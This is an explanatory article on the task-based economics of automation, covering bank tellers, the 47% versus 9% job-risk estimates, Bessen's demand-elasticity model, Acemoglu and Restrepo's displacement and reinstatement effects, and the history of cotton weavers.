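# The task-based view of automation: bank tellers, translators and whether automating tasks destroys jobs

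## Jobs as bundles of tasks

Labor economists who take the task-based view of automation treat a job as a bundle of tasks, and ask which of those tasks a machine can do before asking what will happen to the job. They start with the tasks because a machine can take over part of a job without eliminating it, and may even leave more people doing it. The usual example is the US bank teller. Cash machines took over much of tellers' work, yet the number of tellers held up for decades before falling once customers began to bank on their phones.

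A *task* is a unit of work that produces something, such as a balanced drawer or a processed deposit. A *job* is the set of tasks that an employer pays one worker to do, and an *occupation* is a group of similar jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers*, an entry in the US government's handbook of occupations, lists eight typical duties, each of which is a task. Tellers count the cash in their drawer at the start of a shift, count it again at the end, accept cash and checks, answer questions about accounts, prepare money orders and the like, exchange foreign currency, order bank cards for customers, and record every transaction. The occupation of teller had about 339,200 jobs in 2025.

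A bank could split this work, hiring one person to count drawers and another to answer questions. Bessen (2016), in *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, explains that firms mostly don't because an occupation's skills are hard to separate and training somebody for a single task is rarely worthwhile. A teller who has learned the bank's products and software can use that knowledge in all of these tasks, and a small branch doesn't have enough counting to occupy a full-time employee.

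*Automation* means that a machine or program does a task that a person used to do. For example, the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects newer cash machines to issue debit cards and detect counterfeit notes, which tellers do now. *Augmentation* means that a tool makes a person better or faster at a task the person still does. For example, video kiosks let a teller on a webcam serve more customers from one location. Whether a tool automates or augments a task doesn't determine what happens to the number of jobs. The bureau expects the kiosks to reduce the number of tellers each bank needs, even though a human teller still handles every conversation. The two categories also overlap, because Bessen's definition of automation includes machines that only reduce the time a person spends on a task. His definition excludes self-service, such as airline check-in kiosks, where passengers do work that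 ticket agents used to do and the total amount of human work may not have changed much.

*Exposure* is the share of an occupation's tasks that a technology could do or speed up. Suppose a new machine could accept deposits, record transactions and issue cards. Those are three of a teller's eight duties, so tellers' exposure would be 37.5% if every duty counted equally, and much higher if duties were weighted by time and deposits filled most of the day. Exposure is not a forecast of job loss, because it doesn't account for what the machine costs, whether banks will buy it, or how customers will respond when the service gets cheaper.

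People often treat estimates of exposure as showing more than they measure. *The future of work debate has an evidence problem* (2026), a post by the AI company Cohere, mostly criticizes this habit. Its main example is a 2023 estimate that 80% of US workers have tasks exposed to large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. That estimate, which has since appeared in work by the IMF and the European Parliament, counts everyone with even a few exposed tasks. Estimates of the share of work that is exposed are lower. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* puts the average at around half for the most exposed occupations, which are near the 80th percentile of earnings.

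### Routine and non-routine tasks

Joseph Zeira built an early version of the idea into a model of economic growth in 1998. Firms in the model can switch to a technique that uses more machinery and less labor, but they do so only where wages are high enough to make it profitable. In 2003 David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane made the idea measurable by sorting tasks into routine ones, which follow explicit rules, and non-routine ones, which do not, and dividing each group into cognitive and manual work. A programmer in the 1990s could write down every step of a routine task like counting a cash drawer, but none of the steps of working out what a confused customer wants, so computers were used for the routine work. In the data, an industry's use of computers was correlated with how much routine work its occupations involved.

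Knowing that a job is routine is not enough to predict that automation will eliminate it. Firms consider how much they would save by automating a task as well as whether they can automate it. In an earlier draft of the 2016 paper, Bessen compares an accountant with a file clerk, both of whom do some routine arithmetic. The clerk's day may be more routine, but the accountant's time costs more, so the firm gains more by automating the accountant's arithmetic. Computers also cannot explain the whole decline in routine work, because Autor, Levy and Murnane themselves found that the share of work in routine-intensive occupations began to fall well before computers were common.

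The line between routine and non-routine tasks has also moved. In 2004 Levy and Murnane used a left turn against oncoming traffic as an example of a task too complicated to reduce to rules. Six years later Google announced that it had modified several Toyota Priuses to drive themselves. Nobody had found the rules, but the engineers no longer needed them because a program could now learn from recorded examples of people driving.

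### The 47% and the 9%

The best-known forecast in this field, Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013), estimated that 47% of US employment was at high risk of computerization. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn's *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016) put the US figure at 9%. The two teams did not disagree about what machines could do. Most of the gap arises because the first paper rated whole occupations, while the second rated individual jobs.

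Frey and Osborne began with a workshop at Oxford, where they and a group of machine-learning researchers reviewed occupations in O\*NET, a database commissioned by the US Labor Department. They hand-labeled the 70 occupations they felt surest about. An occupation got a 1 if computer-controlled equipment could do *all* of its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 otherwise. They then trained a statistical classifier on these labels and nine O\*NET ratings, and used it to estimate a probability of automation for all 702 occupations. The ratings covered what they called engineering bottlenecks, the things they thought machines would stay bad at: fine manipulation and work in cramped spaces, originality, and social skills such as persuasion and care. Occupations with a probability above 0.7 were "high risk", and they held 47% of US jobs. Another 19% of jobs were in occupations between 0.3 and 0.7,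 and 33% were in occupations below 0.3.

In 100 rounds of training on half of the labeled occupations and testing on the other half, the classifier scored about 0.89, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. But this shows only that the labels were consistent with the ratings, and the labels are the weak point. Coelli and Borland make this one of their main objections in *Behind the headline number*. The workshop labeled 37 of the 70 occupations fully automatable, including accountants, bank loan officers and couriers. Bessen points out that none of the 37 had been completely automated by 2016. *Automation* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2020) examines the case of loan officers. Software has produced credit scores since 1956, and it works well for consumer credit cards. For a complicated business loan, however, the officer may talk to the firm's customers, form a view of its owners, and keep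 monitoring the loan after the money is lent.

Arntz and colleagues used Frey and Osborne's 2013 scores for occupations to estimate the probability of automation for individual jobs. Their data came from an international survey of adult skills in which workers reported what they do at work. They matched each American in the survey to the score for that person's occupation, estimated how the scores varied with workers' tasks and with characteristics such as education, pay and firm size, and used the result to predict a score for each person's job. People with the same job title often do different things. Bookkeeping and auditing clerks had a 98% probability of automation in the 2013 ranking, but only 24% of them do their jobs without any group work or face-to-face contact. Retail salespeople had a 92% probability, but only 4% work that way. When the estimates took individual workers' tasks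 into account, most jobs moved away from the extremes, and only 9% of American jobs still scored above 70%. The average across 21 countries was also 9%, ranging from 6% in Korea to 12% in Austria.

The 9% figure is also somewhat doubtful. Regression predictions cluster closer to the middle than the data behind them, and the share of jobs above a 70% cut-off is very sensitive to that clustering. A job whose estimated risk falls from 90% to 65% is no longer counted, though it is still at considerable risk. A later OECD paper used a similar approach for 32 countries and, according to beSpacific, put 14% of jobs above 70% and another 32% between 50% and 70%. With a 50% cut-off, the share would be 46%.

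Frey and Osborne raise a deeper objection in their 2023 reappraisal, *Generative AI and the Future of Work*. Machines often eliminate an occupation without doing its tasks. They give the example of lamplighters. Nobody built a robot that could carry a ladder and climb lampposts, and a task-by-task audit would have found the job quite safe. Early electric street lamps each had their own switch, which made the job so easy that children could do it on the way to school. Engineers then moved control of the lamps to substations, and demand for lamplighters dwindled. This redesign made the old list of tasks irrelevant. The objection seems right, and it means that a low exposure score is less reassuring than it looks.

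Frey and Osborne wrote that they made no attempt to estimate how many jobs would actually be automated, so their 47% figure was not a forecast of job losses. They gave the time span as "perhaps a decade or two", which is not over. Many readers still took the figure as a prediction of losses, and as a prediction it has done badly. In a 2022 article for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, Michael Handel collected 27 occupations that prominent writing on automation had named as vulnerable. Their combined employment grew 7.5% from 2008 to 2018, against 6.6% for all occupations. The changes varied widely between occupations, with employment falling by half for telemarketers and growing 32% for customer service representatives.

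As a ranking, the scores have done somewhat better. ITIF's *Oops The Predicted 47 Percent of Job Loss From AI Didn't Happen* (2022), from a Washington think tank, has a correlation of just 0.26 between an occupation's risk score and its job losses from 2013 to 2021. Insurance underwriters, which ITIF gives as the riskiest occupation of all, grew 16.4%. A weak correlation is still a correlation, though, and it points the way Frey and Osborne expected. Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, found the same direction for 2019 to 2024: employment did worse in the high-risk and medium-risk groups than in the low-risk group, while wages rose in all of them. (The pandemic falls inside that window, so some of the gap may have nothing to do with machines.)

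Arntz and colleagues concluded that automation was unlikely to destroy large numbers of jobs, and the occupations in Handel's data fit that conclusion. But their 9% figure relies on the labels from the 2013 workshop, and so on the assumption that creative and social work was safe. In 2013 Frey and Osborne rated software engineers, journalists and scientists as low risk. By 2023 they accepted that AI could replace people in many social tasks done remotely and in creative work that recombines existing ideas, although they doubted that larger models alone would widen the scope much further. Three years later, Broady and colleagues judge that newer systems have narrowed or removed many of the original bottlenecks. Writing and programming now rank among the occupations where AI is most applicable. Repeating the 2016 exercise with today's labels would almost certainly give more than 9%.

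### What became of the occupations of 1950

Bessen traced what had happened by 2010 to the 271 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census. Many had disappeared, but he could attribute only the loss of elevator operators largely to automation. Boardinghouse keepers disappeared because people stopped wanting boardinghouses, and telegraph operators because the telegraph became obsolete. Fox News' *Machines have only completely stolen one US occupation since 1950* includes a breakdown from the news site Quartz, with 32 occupations lost to falling demand and five to obsolescence. The automatic elevator dates from 1900, but the job of elevator operator lasted for decades afterward because Americans took about 50 years to get comfortable riding in one.

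Bessen's figure of one in 271 covers only occupations that disappeared, so an occupation that lost nine-tenths of its workers to machines would still count as a survivor. It also excludes telegraph operators, whose occupation is classed as obsolete rather than automated, even though they lost their jobs to a new technology. The figure does show that in sixty years of heavy automation, including the arrival of the computer, machines almost always took over some of an occupation's tasks without eliminating the occupation, though it may have shrunk.

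### The argument and where it can break

According to the optimistic argument, when machines take over some of the tasks in a job, the remaining tasks still need people, and each worker produces more. The output then costs less to make, so its price falls and customers buy more of it, possibly so much more that the occupation employs as many workers as before, or more.

Any of these steps can fail. Machines can take over every task in a job, as they did with elevator operators, or engineers can redesign the work so that those tasks are no longer needed, as happened with lamplighters.

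The tasks that remain after automation may go to people in a different occupation. Typesetters used to paste up pages from a designer's drawings and redo them after each round of corrections. Desktop publishing software made it easier for designers to produce the finished page themselves, so typesetting jobs shrank and design jobs grew. Bessen, in *Why automation doesn't mean a robot is going to take your job*, describes this as "humans using machines to replace other humans", and the pattern extends well beyond publishing. In US data from 1980 to 2013, employment grew about 1.7% a year faster in occupations with average computer use than it would have with none, but occupations grew more slowly when others in the same industry used computers. With both effects counted, the gain was 0.45% a year. These are associations, and Bessen does not claim that computers caused the growth.

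Cheaper production may also fail to bring in enough new buyers. A firm with little competition can keep the saving as profit, so the price never falls. Or the price may fall when people already have about as much of the product as they want. Frey and Osborne suspect this is true of AI-generated entertainment, because people's time is limited and most would not watch much more Netflix if it were cheaper and better.

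## How automating part of a job changes the number of workers needed

When automation lets each worker produce more, the number of workers an industry needs depends on how much more its customers buy. Bessen (2018), in *AI and Jobs*, gives a short formula for this in one industry. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, model the whole economy, where machines take over some tasks while people find work in others. An occupation can shrink under Bessen's formula even if total employment does not fall in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model.

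### One occupation

Let $L$ be the number of workers, $A$ the output of each worker, $p$ the price of the product and $D(p)$ the quantity that customers buy at that price. Together the workers produce $A \times L$, which has to match what customers buy, so

$$L = \frac{D(p)}{A}$$

A rise in $A$ reduces employment directly, but it also lowers $p$, which raises $D(p)$ and so increases employment. Bessen assumes that wages are the only cost and that firms compete, so the price equals the labor cost of one unit, $p = w/A$, where $w$ is the wage.

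The price elasticity of demand, written $\epsilon$, is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by 1%. If $A$ rises by 1%, each unit needs about 1% less labor, the price falls by about 1%, and customers buy about $\epsilon$% more. Employment therefore changes by about $\epsilon - 1$ percent, which is a rise of half a percent if the elasticity is 1.5 and a fall of half a percent if it is 0.5. If the elasticity is 1, customers spend the same total amount whatever the price. All of that spending goes to wages, so it pays for the same number of workers as before.

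Suppose automation cuts the labor needed per unit by 40% in an occupation with 100 workers, and the price also falls by 40%. If the elasticity of demand is 0.5, customers buy 29% more and the occupation needs only about 77 workers. If it is 2, customers buy almost 2.8 times as much and the occupation grows to about 167 workers.

Rapid progress therefore isn't bad for employment in itself. VoxEU's *Automation and jobs when technology boosts employment* says that productivity growth determines how fast employment changes, and the elasticity of demand determines whether it rises or falls. Bessen uses this against the argument that AI will cause unemployment because it improves so fast, since faster improvement adds jobs faster if demand is elastic. But his argument holds only if people keep some of the tasks and the elasticity stays above 1. Elasticities tend to fall as a market becomes saturated,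 which happens sooner when technology improves faster. Bessen estimates that the elasticity for American cars fell from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007.

### When labor is only part of the cost

Few products consist of nothing but labor. Suppose that wages are half the cost of the product and that materials, buildings and everything else make up the other half. Automation again cuts labor per unit by 40%, but the total cost now falls by only 20%, and so does the price. Employment is

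$$L = 100 \times 0.6 \times 0.8^{-\epsilon}$$

For employment to return to 100 workers, a price cut of only 20% has to lead customers to buy 1.67 times as much as before ($1/0.6$). That requires an elasticity of about 2.3 ($\ln(1.67)/\ln(1.25)$). An elasticity of 2, which raised employment from 100 workers to 167 in the earlier case, now reduces it to 94.

The same 40% saving in labor gives these numbers of workers, starting from 100:

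| Price elasticity of demand | Labor is the whole cost (price falls 40%) | Labor is half the cost (price falls 20%) | Labor is a quarter of the cost (price falls 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 77 | 67 | 63 |
| 1 | 100 | 75 | 67 |
| 2 | 167 | 94 | 74 |
| 3 | 278 | 117 | 82 |
| Break-even elasticity | 1 | 2.3 | 4.8 |

For small improvements, the elasticity of demand needed to keep employment constant is roughly 1 divided by labor's share of the cost. For large improvements it is somewhat higher. So where labor is a small part of the price, saving labor lowers the price only slightly, and demand is unlikely to grow enough to preserve the jobs. Suppose that proofreaders account for 2% of the cost of a book. Software that cut their time per book by 40% would lower the price of the book by 0.8%. Even with an elasticity of 2, only about 61 of every 100 proofreaders would keep their jobs.

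That example is a little misleading because it counts only readers as customers, and publishers buy proofreading too. If proofreading got 40% cheaper, they might order a second pass on every book or start proofreading things they used to print unchecked. Labor is nearly the whole cost of proofreading when it is sold as a separate service, so whether the occupation survives depends on how much more of it publishers want at the lower price, and hardly at all on the price of books.

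The table also leaves out the cost of the machine. In the industry where labor was half the cost, if the machine costs half as much as the labor it saves, the price falls by 10% instead of 20%, and the break-even elasticity rises from 2.3 to 4.8. If the machine costs as much as the labor it saves, the price doesn't fall at all and 60 workers remain, however elastic demand is.

More complex simulations also show that automation can raise unemployment at elasticities well above 1. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labor market in which firms can take on AI workers as well as people, and hiring and firing cost money. Unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points at an elasticity of 1.5 and by 0.7 points at 4, and at 8 the rise is too small to tell from zero. AI ends up doing about a third of the work in each case, but firms that can grow put it into new positions, while firms that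 can't grow use it to replace people. At an elasticity of 1.5, 13.0 of the 21.6 lost jobs come from reduced hiring and 8.6 from layoffs, so counting only layoffs would miss most of the losses.

Some forecasters now use demand elasticity alongside exposure. OpenAI's *The AI Jobs Transition Framework* combines the two with how much a job needs a human, for more than 900 occupations covering 153.7 million US jobs. OpenAI then compared its measure with how people use ChatGPT. Usage data can show where people apply AI, but not how much more customers would buy at a lower price.

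### The whole economy

Bessen's formula takes incomes and all other industries as given, which is reasonable for cloth but much less so for a technology that firms use everywhere. Acemoglu and Restrepo instead begin with all the tasks that go into the economy's output. They place the tasks on a line from $N-1$ to $N$, which always has a length of one, and people's advantage over machines increases from left to right. Capital, meaning machines and software, does the tasks from $N-1$ up to a point $I$, which marks how far automation has got, and people do the tasks from $I$ to $N$.

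Labor demand in this model is the total amount that employers pay workers. It equals output times the labor share, or $W \times L = Y \times s$, where $W$ is the wage, $L$ is now the number of workers in the whole economy, $Y$ is the value of output and $s$ is the part of that value that workers receive. The labor share is

$$s = \frac{1}{1 + \frac{1-\Gamma}{\Gamma}\left(\frac{R/A_K}{W/A_L}\right)^{1-\sigma}}$$

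Here $\Gamma$ (gamma) is the share of tasks that people do, weighted by how much the tasks matter. If productivity is the same in every task, $\Gamma$ equals $N - I$. $R$ is the cost of renting capital, and $A_K$ and $A_L$ are the productivity of capital and of labor, so the fraction in the large brackets compares the cost of a unit of work done by a machine with the cost of one done by a person. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, $\sigma$ (sigma), measures how readily firms shift from one task to another when their relative costs change. When $\sigma$ is 1, the bracket drops out and the labor share equals $\Gamma$.

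In that simple case, with $N$ at 1 and $I$ at 0.4, people do 60% of the tasks and receive 60% of the value of output. If automation then raises $I$ to 0.5, the labor share falls to 50%, which is the *displacement effect*. Automation also makes production cheaper, so output grows and raises the demand for labor in the tasks people still do, which is the *productivity effect*. Output has to grow by 20% for total pay to return to its original level.

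If $N$ then rises from 1 to 1.1, new tasks appear at the right-hand end of the line, where people have the advantage, and the oldest tasks drop off at the left. People now do everything from 0.5 to 1.1, so the labor share returns to 60%. This is the *reinstatement effect*. In the model, new tasks raise both the labor share and labor demand. Automation always lowers the labor share but may raise or lower labor demand.

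This model explains why economists can no longer dismiss worries about automation as quickly as they once did. They used to reply that higher productivity makes people richer, and richer people buy more, so there will always be more work. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* that labor demand rises in line with productivity only if the labor share is constant. The labor share was roughly constant for much of the twentieth century, but since the early 2000s it has fallen in many rich countries, and by about 6 percentage points in the United States.

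### So-so technologies

A firm will install a machine that does a task even slightly more cheaply than a worker. But in the simple case above, with the total amounts of capital and labor held fixed, automating one more task raises total pay only if the machine does the task for less than about 19% of what workers cost. (The logarithm of the ratio of workers' cost to the machine's must exceed $1/s$, here $1/0.6$.) If the machine costs between 19% and 100% as much as the workers, the firm gains by installing it and total pay falls. This condition applies in the short run and becomes easier to meet once firms have had time to build more machines.

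Acemoglu and Restrepo use the term "so-so" technologies for machines that are good enough for firms to adopt but not good enough to raise output much. A much more productive machine may displace just as many people, but it also makes goods much cheaper, and the extra spending creates work elsewhere. Bloomberg's *How ‘Meh’ AI Could Cost Companies More Than It Saves* (2025) reports that Acemoglu fears a future full of so-so automation more than AI that takes over everyone's jobs. Its examples of so-so automation are self-checkout kiosks and automated phone menus.

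Firms may choose so-so technologies to cut high wages rather than because the machines work well. In a later paper, Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that firms tend to automate the work of people who earn more than similar workers elsewhere. The firm saves money, but much of the saving is a transfer from the worker, and the economy produces little more than before. This targeting offset 60–90% of the productivity gains from automation, according to MIT's *Firms often use automation to control certain workers' wages*.

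The gains and losses from automation also reach different people. *Automation: Theory, Evidence, and Outlook* (Restrepo, 2023) extends the model to many groups of workers with different skills, and each group that loses tasks bears its own displacement effect. In *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* (2025), which uses a similar model with many occupations, the productivity effect is the same for every occupation. For example, a telephone operator whose exchange is automated gets the same slightly cheaper phone calls as a nurse. Restrepo concludes that displaced workers can end up with lower real wages and less employment if they can't move into tasks that machines don't do and the productivity gain is modest.

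His model also helps explain why studies of robots and employment seem to contradict each other. VoxEU lists some studies in which firms that adopt robots increase employment, others in which robots have no effect on employment, and one by Acemoglu and Restrepo in which the effect is negative. A firm with robots has lower costs, so it takes customers from its rivals and may well hire, while the rivals shrink. Restrepo warns that job growth at adopting firms is therefore to be expected and doesn't show whether total employment rises or falls.

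### US labor demand since 1947

Nobody observes tasks passing from people to machines across a whole industry, so Acemoglu and Restrepo infer it from US industry data on pay and output. They measure labor demand as total pay per head of population, adjusted for inflation, and split its growth into parts. The first is growth in output per head, which is the productivity effect. The second comes from spending shifting between industries that pay out different shares of their value in wages. The third arises when wages rise faster than the cost of capital, which can change the split between pay and profit within an industry even if people and machines keep doing the same tasks. They calculate this third part from wages and capital costs, setting $\sigma$ to 0.8. They attribute any remaining change in an industry's labor share to $\Gamma$, the share of tasks that people do.

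To separate displacement from reinstatement, they look at each industry over five-year windows. If $\Gamma$ fell, they count the fall as displacement. If it rose, they count the rise as reinstatement. The averages, in percent per year, are as follows:

| | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in total pay per head | 2.5 | 1.33 |
| Productivity effect | 2.4 | 1.54 |
| Displacement effect | −0.48 | −0.70 |
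| Reinstatement effect | 0.47 | 0.35 |

The small remainder comes from shifts between industries and from changes in the relative cost of labor and capital.

In the decades after the Second World War, machines were already displacing workers at a rate of almost half a percent of labor demand a year, but new tasks made up for nearly all of it. After 1987 displacement sped up, especially in manufacturing, while the creation of new tasks slowed. This left a gap of 0.35% a year, or about 10% of labor demand over thirty years. But slower productivity growth accounts for most of the slowdown in the growth of pay per head, nearly 0.9 of about 1.2 percentage points. This fits the explanation based on so-so technologies but doesn't prove it, since productivity growth has many sources besides automation.

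The main weakness of the method is that it measures displacement as a residual. If firms in an industry gained market power and raised their markups, the labor share would fall, and the calculation would count that fall as machines taking tasks. The estimates are consistent with independent evidence, though. Industries where more tasks went to machines by this measure also had more robots and more routine work, and industries where tasks moved toward people had more new job titles. A smaller problem is that an industry that automated many tasks and created many new ones within the same five-year window contributes only the difference, so both effects are probably larger than the table suggests.

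Reinstatement looks less weak when measured by the number of people in new kinds of jobs. Autor and colleagues matched the job descriptions that Americans wrote on census forms and surveys with the Census Bureau's lists of job titles. In 2011–2023, 18.3% of workers had a job whose title had first appeared since 1970. In 1950, 7.2% had one that had appeared since 1930. The two rates are about the same per decade, although they caution that employment in new titles doesn't build up evenly over time. Acemoglu and Restrepo measure pay rather than numbers of workers, so both results can be true.

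An older and much larger estimate, that about 60% of US employment in 2018 was in job titles that didn't exist in 1940, is probably too high. It was calculated from the share of titles in each occupation that are new, assuming that new titles employ as many people as old ones. For titles introduced since 1970, that method puts about one in three workers in new titles, while data on individual workers show fewer than one in five.

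### What the models leave out

Both models compare the situation before automation with the one after everything has adjusted. In practice, a firm can cut the labor in its existing product within a few months but may take years to find customers for more of it. Esposito and Zhang (2026), both at the AI company micro1, simulate this delay in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*. They raise the efficiency of AI computing by 50% and let existing products expand only gradually. If the gain arrives all at once, paid hours fall by 4.6% immediately and take about three years to recover. If it spreads over seven years, hours dip by about 0.2% and recover by the end of that period. With no delay in expanding, the sudden gain reduces hours by only 0.07%.

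Many of this simulation's inputs are assumptions, so it is better as an illustration of why speed matters than as a forecast. After 15 years, paid hours are 0.3% above the starting point in the main case, but 0.5% below it if people prefer to take more of their higher income as leisure. Payroll data up to early 2026 show no difference between industries more and less exposed to language models. Esposito and Zhang point out that this is consistent with either a gradual gain or no effect.

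The new jobs also don't necessarily appear where the old ones were. From 1982 to 1998, while computers spread, newly founded American firms added an average of 2.78 million jobs a year, while existing firms lost almost a million a year on net. When AT&T introduced mechanical switching city by city between 1920 and 1940, the number of telephone operators in a city fell by 50–80% within a decade. In a model with a single kind of worker, those operators would move into new tasks at no cost.

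The evidence on who gets new work is not encouraging for workers displaced by automation. Autor and colleagues find that workers in new kinds of jobs are younger, more educated and more urban than other workers, even within the same detailed occupation. They also earn more, mainly in jobs tied to new technology. Around 1950, production and clerical jobs made up more than 40% of the new work for people without four years of college. They now make up less than a quarter, and health and personal services, which typically pay less, have overtaken them. Bessen (2019) doubts in *Automation and Jobs* that automation will cause mass unemployment, but still expects it to force workers into disruptive moves to new industries and occupations.

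The larger model also leaves out differences in demand across products. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) notes the same gap in production-function models generally. As households get richer, they may not want more cars or fridges, but they are likely to want more health care, so the jobs that growth creates depend on what people buy. Neither model includes the cost of separating one task from the rest of a job, which is high in some occupations, such as radiology.

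Bessen's formula takes the wage as given and calculates only the number of workers. David Autor and Neil Thompson, in an article from MIT Sloan, use taxi drivers to show how automation can also affect pay. Drivers used to need a detailed knowledge of the city's streets, and GPS on a smartphone made that knowledge nearly worthless. People still drove the taxis, but now almost anyone could do the job. A technology that removes the expert part of a job can leave as many people doing it, or more, while making it much harder for them to earn what they used to.

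## Cotton weavers: a century of job growth, then decline

American cotton mills began using power looms in 1814. By the end of the 19th century, weaving a yard of cloth took 98% less work than it had before the looms, yet factories employed more weavers. Bessen (2015), in *Toil and Technology*, discusses this case alongside that of bank tellers. Because each yard needed only 2% as much labor, people had to buy fifty times as much cloth to keep the same number of weavers employed.

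For the cotton industry as a whole, Bessen estimates that output per worker rose nearly 30-fold during the century while consumption of cotton cloth rose 100-fold, so the industry needed a little over three times as much labor at the end of the century as at the start. For weaving alone, *More Machines or Better Machines?* (Bessen 2008) finds that a weaver in 1902 produced over 25 times as much cloth per hour as one a century earlier, which cut the labor per yard by about 96%. A 96% saving leaves twice as much work in each yard as a 98% saving, but consumption grew by more than enough to offset either saving.

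### The tasks the looms left

A handloom weaver raised and lowered the lengthwise threads, sent a shuttle carrying the crosswise thread between them, beat each new thread into place and wound up the finished cloth. The first power looms did all of this. Weavers kept the tasks that came up when something ran out or went wrong. Bessen estimated how often they were needed from trade manuals and from timings on working museum looms. At the speeds of 1835, the shuttle's bobbin ran out of thread about every seven minutes, and the weaver had to stop the loom to replace it. A lengthwise thread broke about once every 45 minutes of running and took a minute to mend. Occasionally the shuttle stuck in the cloth and the loom slammed into it, which could break hundreds of threads that took most of an hour to repair.

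These tasks determined how much cloth a loom produced. Beginners might keep a loom running only 20% of the time because they worked slowly, caused faults and noticed them late. The more looms a weaver had, the more likely it was that two would stop at once. Even so, weavers went from running one handloom to running about two power looms, and seven or eight by 1902.

Inventions explain only part of that increase. Bessen used payroll records from a mill in Lowell, Massachusetts, which kept essentially the same looms from 1835 to 1855. Looms per weaver rose from 1.8 to 3.4, and output per weaver-hour grew 2.9% a year. Bessen estimates that inventions contributed at most 0.3 percentage points of that growth, and that most of the rest came from skills weavers learned on the job. When the mill went from two looms per weaver to three during the depression of 1842, weavers couldn't keep up, and the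 managers slowed the looms by about 15%. About a year and a half later the looms were back at their old speed.

Some historians attribute the extra output to exploitation, with mills making weavers work harder. Bessen replies that weavers had the strongest incentive to work hard in June and July 1842, when they already had the third loom and still earned the old rate per piece. The mill cut that rate in August 1842 and again in January 1843, but output per weaver showed no clear rise until early 1844. The delay is good evidence that weavers needed time to learn, though it doesn't rule out that they also worked harder.

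The weavers' pay rose much less than their output. After the cuts the piece rate was 28% lower, so a weaver who ran three looms as well as she had run two made 50% more cloth but earned only about 8% more. From 1835 to 1855, output per weaver-hour at the mill rose by about 80% and hourly pay by 9.6%. Bessen argues that factory pay stayed flat for decades until skills and training became standardized. Weavers' wages rose sharply compared with those of other workers only in the late 19th century. By then the ability to coordinate work across many looms had become valuable because the looms did everything else.

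### Why cheaper cloth stopped adding jobs

The US broadwoven textile industry, which makes ordinary woven cloth, still employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958, but only 16,000 by 2011. Bessen argues that employment went from growing to shrinking because buyers' response to lower prices changed. Faster automation doesn't explain the reversal, because output per hour in cotton grew at a similar rate while employment was rising and while it was falling.

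In the early 1800s the average adult had one set of clothing. People value a first set of clothes very highly, a second set somewhat less, and curtains and upholstery less again. They buy cloth for each use that is worth more to them than the price. When cloth is expensive, few uses are worth the money, and each price cut adds many more. By the mid-20th century most people had full closets, and further price cuts added few uses. The French engineer Jules Dupuit described in 1844 how lower prices lead to new uses. If stone got cheaper, he wrote, people would start to use it in place of brick or wood, and to pave roads.

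Let $F(p)$ be the share of all possible uses that are worth less than the price $p$, and let $f(p)$ be the density of uses worth exactly that much. With total possible demand set to 1 and wages held constant, the quantity bought and its price elasticity are

$$D(p) = 1 - F(p), \qquad \epsilon = \frac{p\,f(p)}{1 - F(p)}$$

Suppose the value of cloth in its different uses is spread evenly from zero to some top value. When the price is 80% of the top value, people buy cloth for only a fifth of the uses, and the elasticity of demand is 4. The elasticity falls to 1 when the price is 50% of the top value, and to 0.11 when it is 10%. An industry with 100 workers at the first price would have about 156 at the second and 56 at the third, although productivity rises throughout. Employment peaks when the elasticity reaches 1.

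For real industries Bessen assumes a lopsided bell curve, the lognormal, instead of an even spread. He fits it to cloth, steel and vehicles bought per head, with labor productivity as the only input. The curve explains over 98% of the variation in each case, and it gives these elasticities at the start and end of the data:

| Product | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
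| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars and trucks | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

At an elasticity of 0.02, nearly all of any saving in labor comes out of employment.

Rising incomes, which economists have more often used to explain such patterns, account for only part of them. As people get richer, they spend a smaller share of their money on necessities such as clothing. That fits the late 20th century but doesn't explain why cloth behaved like a luxury in the 19th. Nor does it explain the timing of the booms, each of which followed an invention in its own industry. Steel grew rapidly after American firms adopted the Bessemer process in 1856, and cars after Henry Ford's assembly line in 1913. Prices also fell much more than incomes rose. From 1810 to 2011 income per head rose 30-fold, while output per hour in cotton rose more than 800-fold.

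Population growth also did much to sustain employment. The US census counted 5.3 million people in 1800 and 76 million in 1900. If each American had kept using the same amount of cloth, a 30-fold rise in productivity would have left the industry with about half its original labor, rather than the thirtieth it would have needed with a constant population. Bessen's employment figures take population into account, but a summary that mentions only elasticity leaves it out. An industry whose customer base grows more slowly needs demand to respond more strongly to falling prices to keep its workers.

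Growth in one industry also eliminated jobs in others. American production of carriages and buggies fell from 538,000 in 1914 to 34,000 in 1921, and the job losses in carriage making don't appear in the car industry's employment figures.

### How much of the decline was trade

Imports are the obvious rival explanation for the lost textile jobs. To separate the two, Bessen calculated how many production workers each industry would have had if only productivity and demand had changed. The figures are in thousands:

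| Year | Textiles, actual | Textiles, predicted | Steel, actual | Steel, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 350 | 336 | 550 | 514 |
| 1995 | 120 | 134 | | |
| 2011 | 16 | 98 | 100 | 153 |

By this estimate, rising productivity without enough new demand explains 71% of the textile jobs lost from 1950 to 2011 and 80% of the steel jobs. In textiles, the model accounts for almost nine-tenths of the losses up to 1995 but only 35% after that. Without trade and other forces outside the model, such as the recession and changing tastes, the textile industry would have had about six times as many workers in 2011 as it did.

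Imported cloth did little of the damage, since net imports were only 8.9% of domestic production in 2005. The mills lost customers because foreign competition wiped out much of the American clothing industry. Bessen's measure of consumption misses the cloth in clothes sewn abroad, so he stops fitting his demand curve for textiles in 1995. He stops in 1982 for steel. His predictions for 2011 therefore extend the curves 16 and 29 years past the data he fitted. This is probably fine for textiles, because demand had almost stopped responding to price by 1995. The steel prediction is less reliable, since aluminum and other materials may have been replacing steel in cars and cans since the 1970s.

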